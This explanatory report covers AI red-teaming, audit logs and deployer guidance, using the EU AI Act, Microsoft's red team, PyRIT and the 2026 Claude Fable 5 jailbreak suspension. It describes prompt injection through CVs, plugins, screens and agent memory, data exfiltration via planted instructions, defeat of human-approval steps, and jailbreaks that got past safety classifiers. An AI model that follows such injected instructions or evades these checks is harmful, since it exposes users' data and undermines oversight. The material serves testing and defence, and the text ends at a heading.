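# Red-teaming, audit logging and deployer guidance in the release of AI systems

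## What happens before an AI system is released

Companies use red-teaming, audit logging and deployer guidance to look for an AI system's failures, keep track of them and warn customers about them. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or do harm so that its makers can fix the faults. An audit log automatically records the system's events so that others can check later what happened. Deployer guidance is what the maker writes for the organisations that will use the system, covering its purpose, its known limits and the human oversight it needs. Much of the work on all three happens before release, because nobody can recover an event that the product never recorded, and a warning does little good once a customer has built its working routine around the product.

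### A hiring chatbot, from model to launch

In a hypothetical example, a retailer with 300 shops gets more job applications than its managers can read. A software firm sells it a chatbot that asks applicants about their experience and the shifts they can work, scores their answers and recommends whom to interview. The firm rents the chatbot's underlying language model from an AI laboratory rather than training its own.

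The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that treats AI largely as a matter of product safety, defines the roles of these parties. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. So the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the chatbot, and the retailer is the deployer. The users are the applicants and the managers who read the scores. If the retailer had commissioned the chatbot and run it under its own brand, it could also be a provider, with a provider's duties.

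The software firm first decides what the chatbot is for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends bringing in red-teamers at this point to ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the product must never do. It criticizes many AI companies for testing only what they have already built. In Europe this choice also has legal weight, because a system's "intended purpose" includes whatever the provider wrote in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

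By now the laboratory's staff and outside experts have tried to get its model to help with weapons or malware. They have also run evaluations, which are repeatable, scored tests. None of this testing involved job applicants. The laboratory publishes the results in a system card and issues a usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with the model.

The firm therefore has to red-team the chatbot itself or pay someone else to do it. One tester hides white text in a CV instructing the chatbot to give top marks. This is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material that an AI system reads divert it from its user's task. Another tester asks for the previous applicant's phone number. A third asks whether a pregnancy will count against her, and a fourth answers every question in clumsy English. When the testers find a pattern, the firm turns it into an evaluation. For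 example, it might run the same 500 applications twice, changing only the names, and count how often the recommendation changes.

Meanwhile the engineers decide what the chatbot will record. To investigate a complaint that arrives six months later, the firm needs the conversation, the version of the model, the version of its own instructions to the model, and a record of what the manager then did, in addition to times and scores. But a full set of conversations contains a lot of applicants' personal data, which somebody has to protect and eventually delete. The contract has to settle who holds the log, because the provider builds it but the deployer's staff and applicants generate most of its contents.

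The firm can finish the instructions for use only after it has the test results. The instructions should list the languages and kinds of job that the firm tested, and show the retailer which decisions need a person. They should also cover what the Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. A clear example is a busy manager who treats the score as the decision.

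If the firm later lets the chatbot open managers' calendars and book interviews by itself, the chatbot becomes an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The European Commission says that the Act does not legally define agents, but that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models still cover them.

### When the model passes and the system fails

The laboratory tested a model, but the retailer is buying a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions of the two terms derive from a few texts by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and that each OECD revision blurred the boundary further. They propose usable definitions of their own. The model is the trained parameters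 (the numbers set during training) together with the architecture that determines how a computer calculates with them. The system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts.

By this definition, the chatbot's model excludes the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), its database of job descriptions and the setting that controls how random the wording is. It would include a small add-on that the firm trained on records of past hires. A filter that blocks abusive messages would be part of the model only if it had trained parameters of its own.

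Suppose the firm's standing instructions include a preference for applicants with a steady work history. The model follows this instruction, and the chatbot marks down parents returning to work. The laboratory's tests could hardly have caught this, because the instruction did not exist when the laboratory ran them.

Real hiring chatbots have had security failures even further from the model. Paradox.ai sells one named Olivia, and more than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through the website where it runs, according to Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details*. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry attacked that site. They first tried prompt injection, which failed, according to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*. Then they noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's own staff and got in by using "123456" as both username and password.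 Inside, they found a flaw that let people reach records without the software checking their right to see them. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, identified it as an insecure direct object reference.

Krebs on Security (2025), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, put the exposure at 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Paradox.ai replied that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing candidate information, and that it was confident, "based on our records", that no other outsider had used the account. The language model did not cause the exposure. The company had left its store of applicants' chats open, though its logs supported its claim that the damage was small.

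The episode fits the main complaint of Majumdar and colleagues, that AI red-teaming concentrates on the model and neglects what surrounds it. It also shows that testing more widely doesn't guarantee finding every flaw. Paradox.ai had commissioned yearly penetration tests, in which hired attackers probe a company's computers, and all of them missed the account.

Courts and regulators have also had to decide whether a fault lies in a model or in the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers and not the underlying model, because components they had added had drawn the material out of it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures.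 The concern was about the model, but the disclosures changed the system. Any personal data that training had already put into the model may well have stayed there.

### How tests, guidance and logs depend on one another

Testers at the invented firm find that the chatbot marks down applicants who write in short, ungrammatical sentences. The engineers halve the effect but cannot remove the rest. So the firm writes into the instructions that a manager must read the conversation before rejecting anyone, and it logs each time a manager opens one. Three months after launch, the firm sees from the log that managers at forty shops reject most applicants without opening anything, so it knows the instruction does not work. It can keep the reject button inactive until the manager has opened the conversation, and it can include hurried managers in the next round of tests.

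If the testers had missed the fault, nobody would have thought to log whether managers read conversations, and the firm would have kept trusting its instruction. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track what red-teamers find, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not broken something else. They regard red-teaming without these steps as done for show. The AI Act calls the later part of this cycle post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from use to spot when it must correct the product.

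### Where the three practices came from

Red-teaming began as a war game. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours from there to Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators attack classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In their account, red-teaming lost part of its purpose when it moved to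 AI, because the military practice was meant to challenge plans and assumptions, while the AI version is mostly a search for bad outputs.

Audit logs descend from bookkeeping. An accountant who doubts a figure in a ledger can trace it back through the entries to an invoice or receipt, and that path is the audit trail. In 1980 James P. Anderson, a consultant writing for the US Air Force, proposed searching computers' audit trails for signs of misuse. In 1983 the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the "Orange Book", required the more secure classes of system to keep an audit trail and protect it from alteration. A chatbot's log has to include the answers themselves because, unlike an accountant's sum, they may not come out the same when rerun. Many systems choose words partly at random, and providers replace the underlying models.

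Guidance for deployers comes from product labelling, and its closest precedent is the labelling of medical devices. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines instructions for use as the manufacturer's information on a device's intended purpose, its proper use and any precautions. The AI Act's definition repeats the purpose and the proper use nearly word for word. But a general-purpose model, unlike a thermometer, has thousands of uses, so its maker cannot write instructions that fit them all.

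In 2019 the machine-learning researchers Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a label for models called the model card. It is a page or two that lists a model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit and how well it performs for different groups of people. System cards developed from this idea. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and those for the largest models can run to well over a hundred pages on tests, risks and safeguards. The name is slightly misleading, because a laboratory's system card typically covers the model with the laboratory's own safeguards. The retailer would find nothing in it about the software firm's chatbot.

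### Laws, standards, frameworks and company rules

How much of this work the software firm may skip depends on who wrote the rule, and a law binds the firm whether it agrees or not. The AI Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, and the Commission lists risk management, logs, human oversight and instructions for deployers among the duties of a high-risk provider. Those duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses on the same list, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. Legislators had postponed the date, partly because the supporting standards were late.

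A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the matching legal requirement. Providers can also prove compliance in other ways. The first such standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

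EU law gives no such reward for following a voluntary framework. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, sorts the work under four headings (govern, map, measure, manage), and nobody fines a company for ignoring it. Company policy is weaker still, because the company can change it at any time. One such policy is Paradox.ai's requirement, since 2020, that its partners log in through a single sign-on service with a second proof of identity.

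EN 18286 and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), are management-system standards, which govern how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and correction of the problems those audits find. It did not become the EU's standard because the Commission's AI Office judged it not fully aligned with the Act, Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft of EN 18286 reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines quality as compliance with every requirement of the Act that applies to providers. Its chapters range from design and validation to suppliers, product changes and the reporting of serious incidents.

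EN 18286 mainly supports one article of the Act, Article 17, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standards bodies' announcement, says the standard "changes everything". Companion standards, still in development in October 2026, are to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A management system also does not specify how many people should attack the hiring chatbot, for how long, or what failure rate is low enough to launch.

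Paradox.ai's history suggests that security audits can miss serious weaknesses. In February 2019 the company announced that it had passed audits against ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security, and SOC 2, a similar American scheme. The account with the password "123456" was in use that year. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that at the time it had not held its contractors to its internal security standards.

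## How Microsoft's red team tests AI products

Microsoft has had a team attacking its own AI systems since 2018. The team first tested conventional machine-learning models, but chatbots and image generators later arrived faster than people could test them by hand. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Microsoft employees, describes how the team works and what it has learned.

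By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 exercises, according to Microsoft. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants) 15%, SC Media reported. So about three quarters of the products were software built around a model.

### From scope to retest

Testers start with what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records, and a mistake in a patient's summary can hurt somebody. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore advise working backwards from the harm to the attacks that might cause it. The system's abilities also narrow the range of attacks to test, because a small model that cannot decode a scrambled message will not follow an instruction hidden in one.

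Next the team picks a person to imitate, often a criminal such as a scammer. But a chatbot can also fail users who aren't attacking it. In one case study, the testers played users in distress, including people who spoke of harming themselves, and looked at how a chatbot answered.

How much access testers get depends largely on whom they pose as. With the hiring chatbot described earlier, a tester posing as an applicant would have the chat window and the CV upload, while one posing as a dishonest manager would have a login. In black-box testing, testers see only what such a person would see, while in white-box testing they also have the code, the standing instructions or the model's parameters. With the parameters, they can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that real attackers seldom do this, because simpler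 methods often work just as well.

The testers then probe the product by hand, rewording requests and spreading them over several turns. When they tested a model that accepts images, they got harmful answers much more easily by overlaying instructions on an image than by typing them.

Prompt injection is an obvious attack to try on any product that reads emails, web pages or files, because language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material. In one exercise, the team first got a product to reveal its internal functions. The testers then planted instructions, written by hand, that made the product write a script calling those functions. Running the script sent out private user data.

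Once an attack works, software can repeat it with hundreds of variations. Repetition matters because the same prompt may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Someone then has to score the results. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how testers at the data company Scale AI do this. They agree on what counts as a violation before they begin, and they score the request separately from the answer. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

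The testers send their findings to the engineers responsible for the product, who fix what they can. The testers then attack again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle, and Microsoft went through several rounds of it with Phi-3, a family of small language models.

RAMPART, a free tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, is meant to prevent later changes to a product from undoing a fix unnoticed. Engineers turn each finding into a test that runs automatically whenever the code changes, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). Because a model's behaviour varies, they can run a test many times and set a pass mark. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That is lenient for an agent that can delete files or send money, since an attacker can try again. A handful of runs is also weak evidence, because an agent that misbehaves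 once in ten runs, on average, will get through ten runs without misbehaving about 35% of the time.

### How the team writes up a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every finding under the same five headings. Here are two of their case studies set out that way.

| | Video service | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | An AI application that processes uploaded videos | A chatbot built on a language model |
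| **Actor** | A malicious user | A user in distress, with no wish to do harm |
| **Technique** | Scan the service, then upload a specially made file | Hold conversations of several turns about, for example, depression or self-harm |
| **Weakness** | An outdated video component that let the file direct the server to internal addresses | Inadequate safety training of the model |
| **Impact** | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

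Listing the weakness separately from the impact makes it clearer who has to act. In the video case, the engineers updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. Retraining would not have helped. The chatbot has no faulty part to replace, so its makers can retrain the model or change its instructions, and then a person has to judge whether the new answers are better for someone in distress.

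### Testing the model and testing the product

Testing the model alone would have missed the video flaw. It would also have missed much of the data theft described above, which depended on functions that the product's engineers had connected to the model.

Testing only the finished product also fails to show which safeguards are stopping harmful output. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, released in autumn 2025, in layers. Testers first attacked the raw model with all external filters off, and it produced some harmful images. They then switched on filters for the text going in and the images coming out. Most of what still got through was mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors for it.

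In the last round, the team looked at child safety. The model sometimes drew children when the prompt hadn't mentioned any, such as when it was asked for people on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

The successor, MAI-Image-2, is available through Bing Image Creator and Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. Each has its own safeguards, so a good test result in one does not remove the need to test the other.

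### Automated attacks and their graders

Microsoft's testers automate much of the repetitive work with the Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT), which is free for anyone to use. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the team developed the toolkit alongside its own exercises and used it on products including the Copilots and Phi-3.

A tester gives PyRIT a goal, such as getting a shop's assistant to reveal another customer's order. A language model playing the attacker writes an opening message, which PyRIT can translate or encode before sending it to the target. A grader, which may be a search for certain words or another language model working from written criteria, then checks the reply. If the grader finds that the attack has failed, the attacking model reads the reply and tries something else, until an attack succeeds or it runs out of turns. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) described a version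 for customers, the AI Red Teaming Agent, with more than 20 attack strategies.

All of this depends on the grader's accuracy. Suppose a team runs 1,000 attacks and 20 succeed. The grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies, so it reports 67 successes, of which 49 are false. The engineers then fix the product, and when the team repeats the attacks, only 5 succeed but the grader reports about 54. Reported successes have fallen by only a fifth, even though real ones have fallen by three quarters, so a manager might well conclude that the fix had hardly worked.

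In a multi-turn conversation, the grader's mistakes also change the attack itself. If the grader wrongly records a success, the conversation ends before the attack has worked, and if it misses a real success, the attacker keeps looking for a weakness it has already found.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think language models are good enough to grade simple matters, such as whether a reply contains a slur, but not specialised content in medicine or chemistry, which they want human experts to judge. Microsoft's measurement researchers have since found "significant validity gaps" in grading by language models and in common red-teaming metrics, according to the 2026 transparency report.

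One of those metrics is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare success rates that do not measure the same thing. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time. For the same attack on the same model, one team could correctly report 1% by counting each try separately, and another could correctly report 63% by counting any success in 100 tries.

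Oathout and colleagues compared models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave violating answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%, and two did so on less than 1%. All the models received the same prompts, so differences in prompts can't explain the gap, and it is too wide to be an accident of grading. The exact figures depend on how Scale distinguished helpful code from harmful code.

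### What changed with agents

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can do damage through its actions even when its text looks fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while sending data out through one of its tools. It therefore asks testers to find sequences of inputs that lead to a harmful action. It also treats the agent's records as part of the test, so if testers cause a failure and cannot tell from the log how it happened, they should report that as a second finding.

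In April 2025, Microsoft's team published a list of ways that agents fail, based largely on interviews and on thinking through possible attacks. After a year of attacking agents in actual use, the team added seven categories in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). In one, an outside plugin's description contains instructions to the agent. In another, material on a screen looks harmless to a person but directs an agent that operates the computer by sight. In a third, information introduced early in a long session skews what the agent does much later.

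Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable attack. If an agent kept a memory between sessions, one successful injection could be enough, because the agent carried the planted instruction into later sessions. Testers often learned how a system worked by asking it. They defeated human approval, the step at which a person has to agree before the agent acts, more consistently than any other control. Microsoft describes these frequencies only as "high" or "very high" and gives no counts.

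The result about approval matters to anyone who writes guidance for deployers, because many makers of agents probably rely on an instruction like "A person must approve each payment". Microsoft now advises teams to test the approval screen as a security control. It also found that most systems could not analyse a whole session, which is necessary to notice an attack made of small, innocent-looking steps.

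PyRIT does not yet cover everything needed to test agents. Testers can set it to score an agent's tool calls instead of its text, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT does not itself run an agent or check that the limits on the agent's access hold. Testers therefore have to build a realistic environment around PyRIT.

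*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents an AI agent that runs red-teaming exercises, with software that sorts the findings by severity. Its developers tried it on Meta's Llama Scout model, and they say it helps testers by sparing them from interpreting the results by hand. That benefit is doubtful, since testers catch a bad grader by reading the results themselves.

The number of products to test helps explain the pressure to automate. Microsoft's team ran more than 100 exercises in 2025, 1.5 times as many as in 2024. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release. The two periods overlap only in part, and one exercise can cover several products, but the central team cannot have attacked more than a small share of the 2,500. The rest depended on the product teams' own assessments and on standard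 tests.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that no internal team has all the language skills, regional knowledge and expertise that red teaming needs. The company has given money to 18 university laboratories and is recruiting outside specialists to join its exercises.

### What red-teamers say about the job

Microsoft's documents describe how the company wants red-teaming done. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes how it is done elsewhere, based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. They came from technology companies, testing contractors, universities and government projects. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been doing the work for less than a year. The researchers found them through social networks and personal referrals,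 so the interviews can show what happens in some organisations but not how common it is.

Companies tended to call these testers in late. Eleven described starting after the software was built, and four just before release. A serious finding at that stage would mean delay, and some managers did not want to hear about one. One tester recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of an exercise that the testers should let the defenders win.

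Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. The team reached a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The team also got the system to produce fake disaster reports, which the managers at first thought might make good publicity on social media. When the managers understood the implications, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defending engineers could not fix it.

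Other organisations limited in advance what testers could find. One outside expert received a government-supplied list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. This partly reflects Chinese rules on content, but organisations anywhere could take the same attitude. An engineer at an online retailer said of compliance with AI safety rules that "we'll aim to be the second least", reasoning that regulators go after the worst offender.

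Eleven of 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One exception was the use of ChatGPT to turn a few convincing pieces of misinformation into many, which let a small team keep up with a larger group of defenders.

The strain on testers came partly from reviewing violent or pornographic output all day, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the task to women. Testers also had little standing. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. On another, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns, who were unlikely to be able to delay a launch.

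Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn about the mental toll of red-teaming and say that organisations should let testers step away from disturbing material when they need to. They do not say how often Microsoft's managers overrule the team.

### The charge that red-teaming is for show

A year before Microsoft's paper, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed recent industry exercises and existing research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found little agreement on what red-teaming means or what its role in regulation should be. They accept that a company can use red-teaming internally to help make its AI safer, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

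Majumdar and colleagues also say that most testing is in English and that few of the employees who do it know much about law, language or culture. They criticize the habit of treating red-teaming as a hunt for "gotcha" results.

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept some of the scepticism. They do not think anyone can guarantee that an AI system is safe, and they say the work of securing one never ends. Their aim, borrowed from computer security, is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They also distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarks, which measure harms already defined, while red-teamers look for new harms and for harms specific to a product. Microsoft's mix of targets, along with cases like the video service, is a good answer to the narrower complaint about testing models and ignoring everything around them.

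The charge that red-teaming is theatre is harder for outsiders to answer. In the video case, the testers found a flaw and the engineers fixed it, as they should. The weather company's managers stopped the test because it was succeeding. Yet both companies could truthfully tell a customer that a red team had attacked their product. An unfixed finding does not prove bad faith either, since Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not act on every risk its testers identify. A count of what the testers found, what the company fixed and which risks it chose to accept would distinguish the two kinds of company, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give one.

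### What the guidance documents ask for

Several bodies have tried to supply the common definition that Feffer and Sinha found missing. In July 2024, NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) as a supplement to its voluntary risk framework. The profile treats red-teaming as one method among many and concentrates on who does it. The testers may be members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI system. NIST wants teams with varied backgrounds because the quality of the results depends on who does the testing. It also advises organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them, and suggests testing for prompt injection, among other attacks. The profile sets no minimum number of testers or hours, and no failure rate that should stop a release.

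OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025, which is closer to a working manual. It divides red-teaming into four parts: the model, how developers have built it into a product, the surrounding infrastructure, and behaviour in use, including how people and agents interact with the system. A team following the guide would have had reason to check the outdated component in Microsoft's video service, which a team that read only NIST's list of attacks on models might not have checked. OWASP also cannot require anyone to follow its guide.

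The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also have a project on red-teaming, numbered 42119-7, within a series on testing AI. It was still in development in 2025.

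## Claude Fable 5 and the jailbreak found after launch

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model to date, after its staff and outside testers had spent weeks attacking it. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the model because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get around its safeguards. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone and brought it back on 1 July. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be before a company should withdraw a product, and the industry had no agreed way to measure severity.

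### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same trained network with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Since April, the company had limited an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, to similar partners while it worked on safeguards strong enough for a general release.

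Hacking was the main worry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of software. With safeguards off, it succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88%), while Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, succeeded in 9%. The test left out some of the defences that Firefox has in everyday use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once inside them.

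Fable's main protection is a set of safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check what goes into and comes out of the model. For hacking, the check has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. If the probe flags something, a second language model examines the conversation, and both results determine whether the conversation is blocked. On a benchmark of browser exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. The testing firm 10a Labs found that the classifiers reacted to a pattern of requests as well as to risky words.

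In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their products directly to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. A deployer has to decide what its product does when a request is blocked. It also needs to log which model answered, or it will struggle to explain why two similar requests got answers of different quality.

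Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved any switch to the weaker model. That figure is an average over all users, and a security engineer would see far more switches than a novelist.

### Four kinds of request and a margin for error

Attackers and defenders of computer systems need many of the same skills, so a ban on all cybersecurity topics would hurt defenders, the people Anthropic most wants to help. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

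| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Blocks until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
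| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allows, apart from mistakes |

A penetration tester working for a bank and a criminal attacking it might type the same sentence. The only difference is that the tester has the bank's permission, which a classifier cannot check.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A dangerous request then has to look clearly safe to get through, and a jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier gets the attacker something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It admitted at launch that the safeguards might block some harmless requests, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

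Attackers are rare, so most of the people such a filter interrupts will be innocent, even if it works well. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 sessions belong to attackers and the classifiers interrupt 4,000 of the 100,000. Even if they catch every attacker, the other 3,900 interruptions, about 98% of the total, fall on people doing nothing wrong.

### What the testers found before launch

Anthropic worked with the security company Gray Swan to run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. By 5 June the public competition had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. Two participants found jailbreaks that worked on one task each, both among the simpler ones.

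Anthropic's launch announcement presented this as evidence about Fable's classifiers, although the public competitors were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. A private competition on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic lists other limits in the system card. Competitors could not connect their own software to the model to automate attacks, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

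AISI's professional red team got further. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole attack. AISI was still extending the method on release day. It cautioned that the time its testers took did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because they had been adapting to an unfamiliar kind of test.

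Another firm, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. It then needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. The firm ALICE found that the classifiers were inconsistent on borderline requests, but it could not complete any of the tasks.

An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none. AISI's quick success shows that testing known techniques reveals little about new ones. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that, from a larger catalogue, 130 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the suspension cut the Fable test short.

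Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse. It had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind after a block, which the bounty's competitors could not do. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

Fable was therefore much harder to misuse than its predecessors, but testers had already partly jailbroken it by launch day. Anthropic did not claim otherwise, and expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It planned to detect and fix later jailbreaks, which is partly why it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days.

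### How small chances add up

The 63% figure given earlier, for an attack that works 1% of the time and gets 100 tries, assumes that the tries are independent. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
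|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

By the same formula, if the true success rate were 0.1%, a run of 2,000 failures like the private bounty's would still happen about 14% of the time. The bounty's result therefore cannot rule out that rate, at which an attacker with 1,000 tries would probably succeed.

Real attackers also break the assumption of independence, mostly to their own advantage. They learn from each blocked attempt, keeping what seemed to help and changing the rest. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance per try and doubles it after every 20 tries. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is then about 46%, compared with 10% if the chance per try stays at 0.1%. An attacker who finds a method that works can also share it, and the next person then needs hardly any luck.

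The assumption can also fail in the defender's favour. If an attacker sends the same message 100 times to a classifier that always gives it the same verdict, the last 99 tries achieve nothing. The company may also notice the attempts and close the account. Bounty competitors could not automate or rewind their attempts, which slowed their learning, so their failure rate probably makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

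### The order of 12 June

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a jailbreak its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

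The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export-control powers to forbid access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

A hacker had also claimed to have a jailbreak that week, soon after the launch, but Anthropic denied that it was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

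### Whether the finding justified a recall

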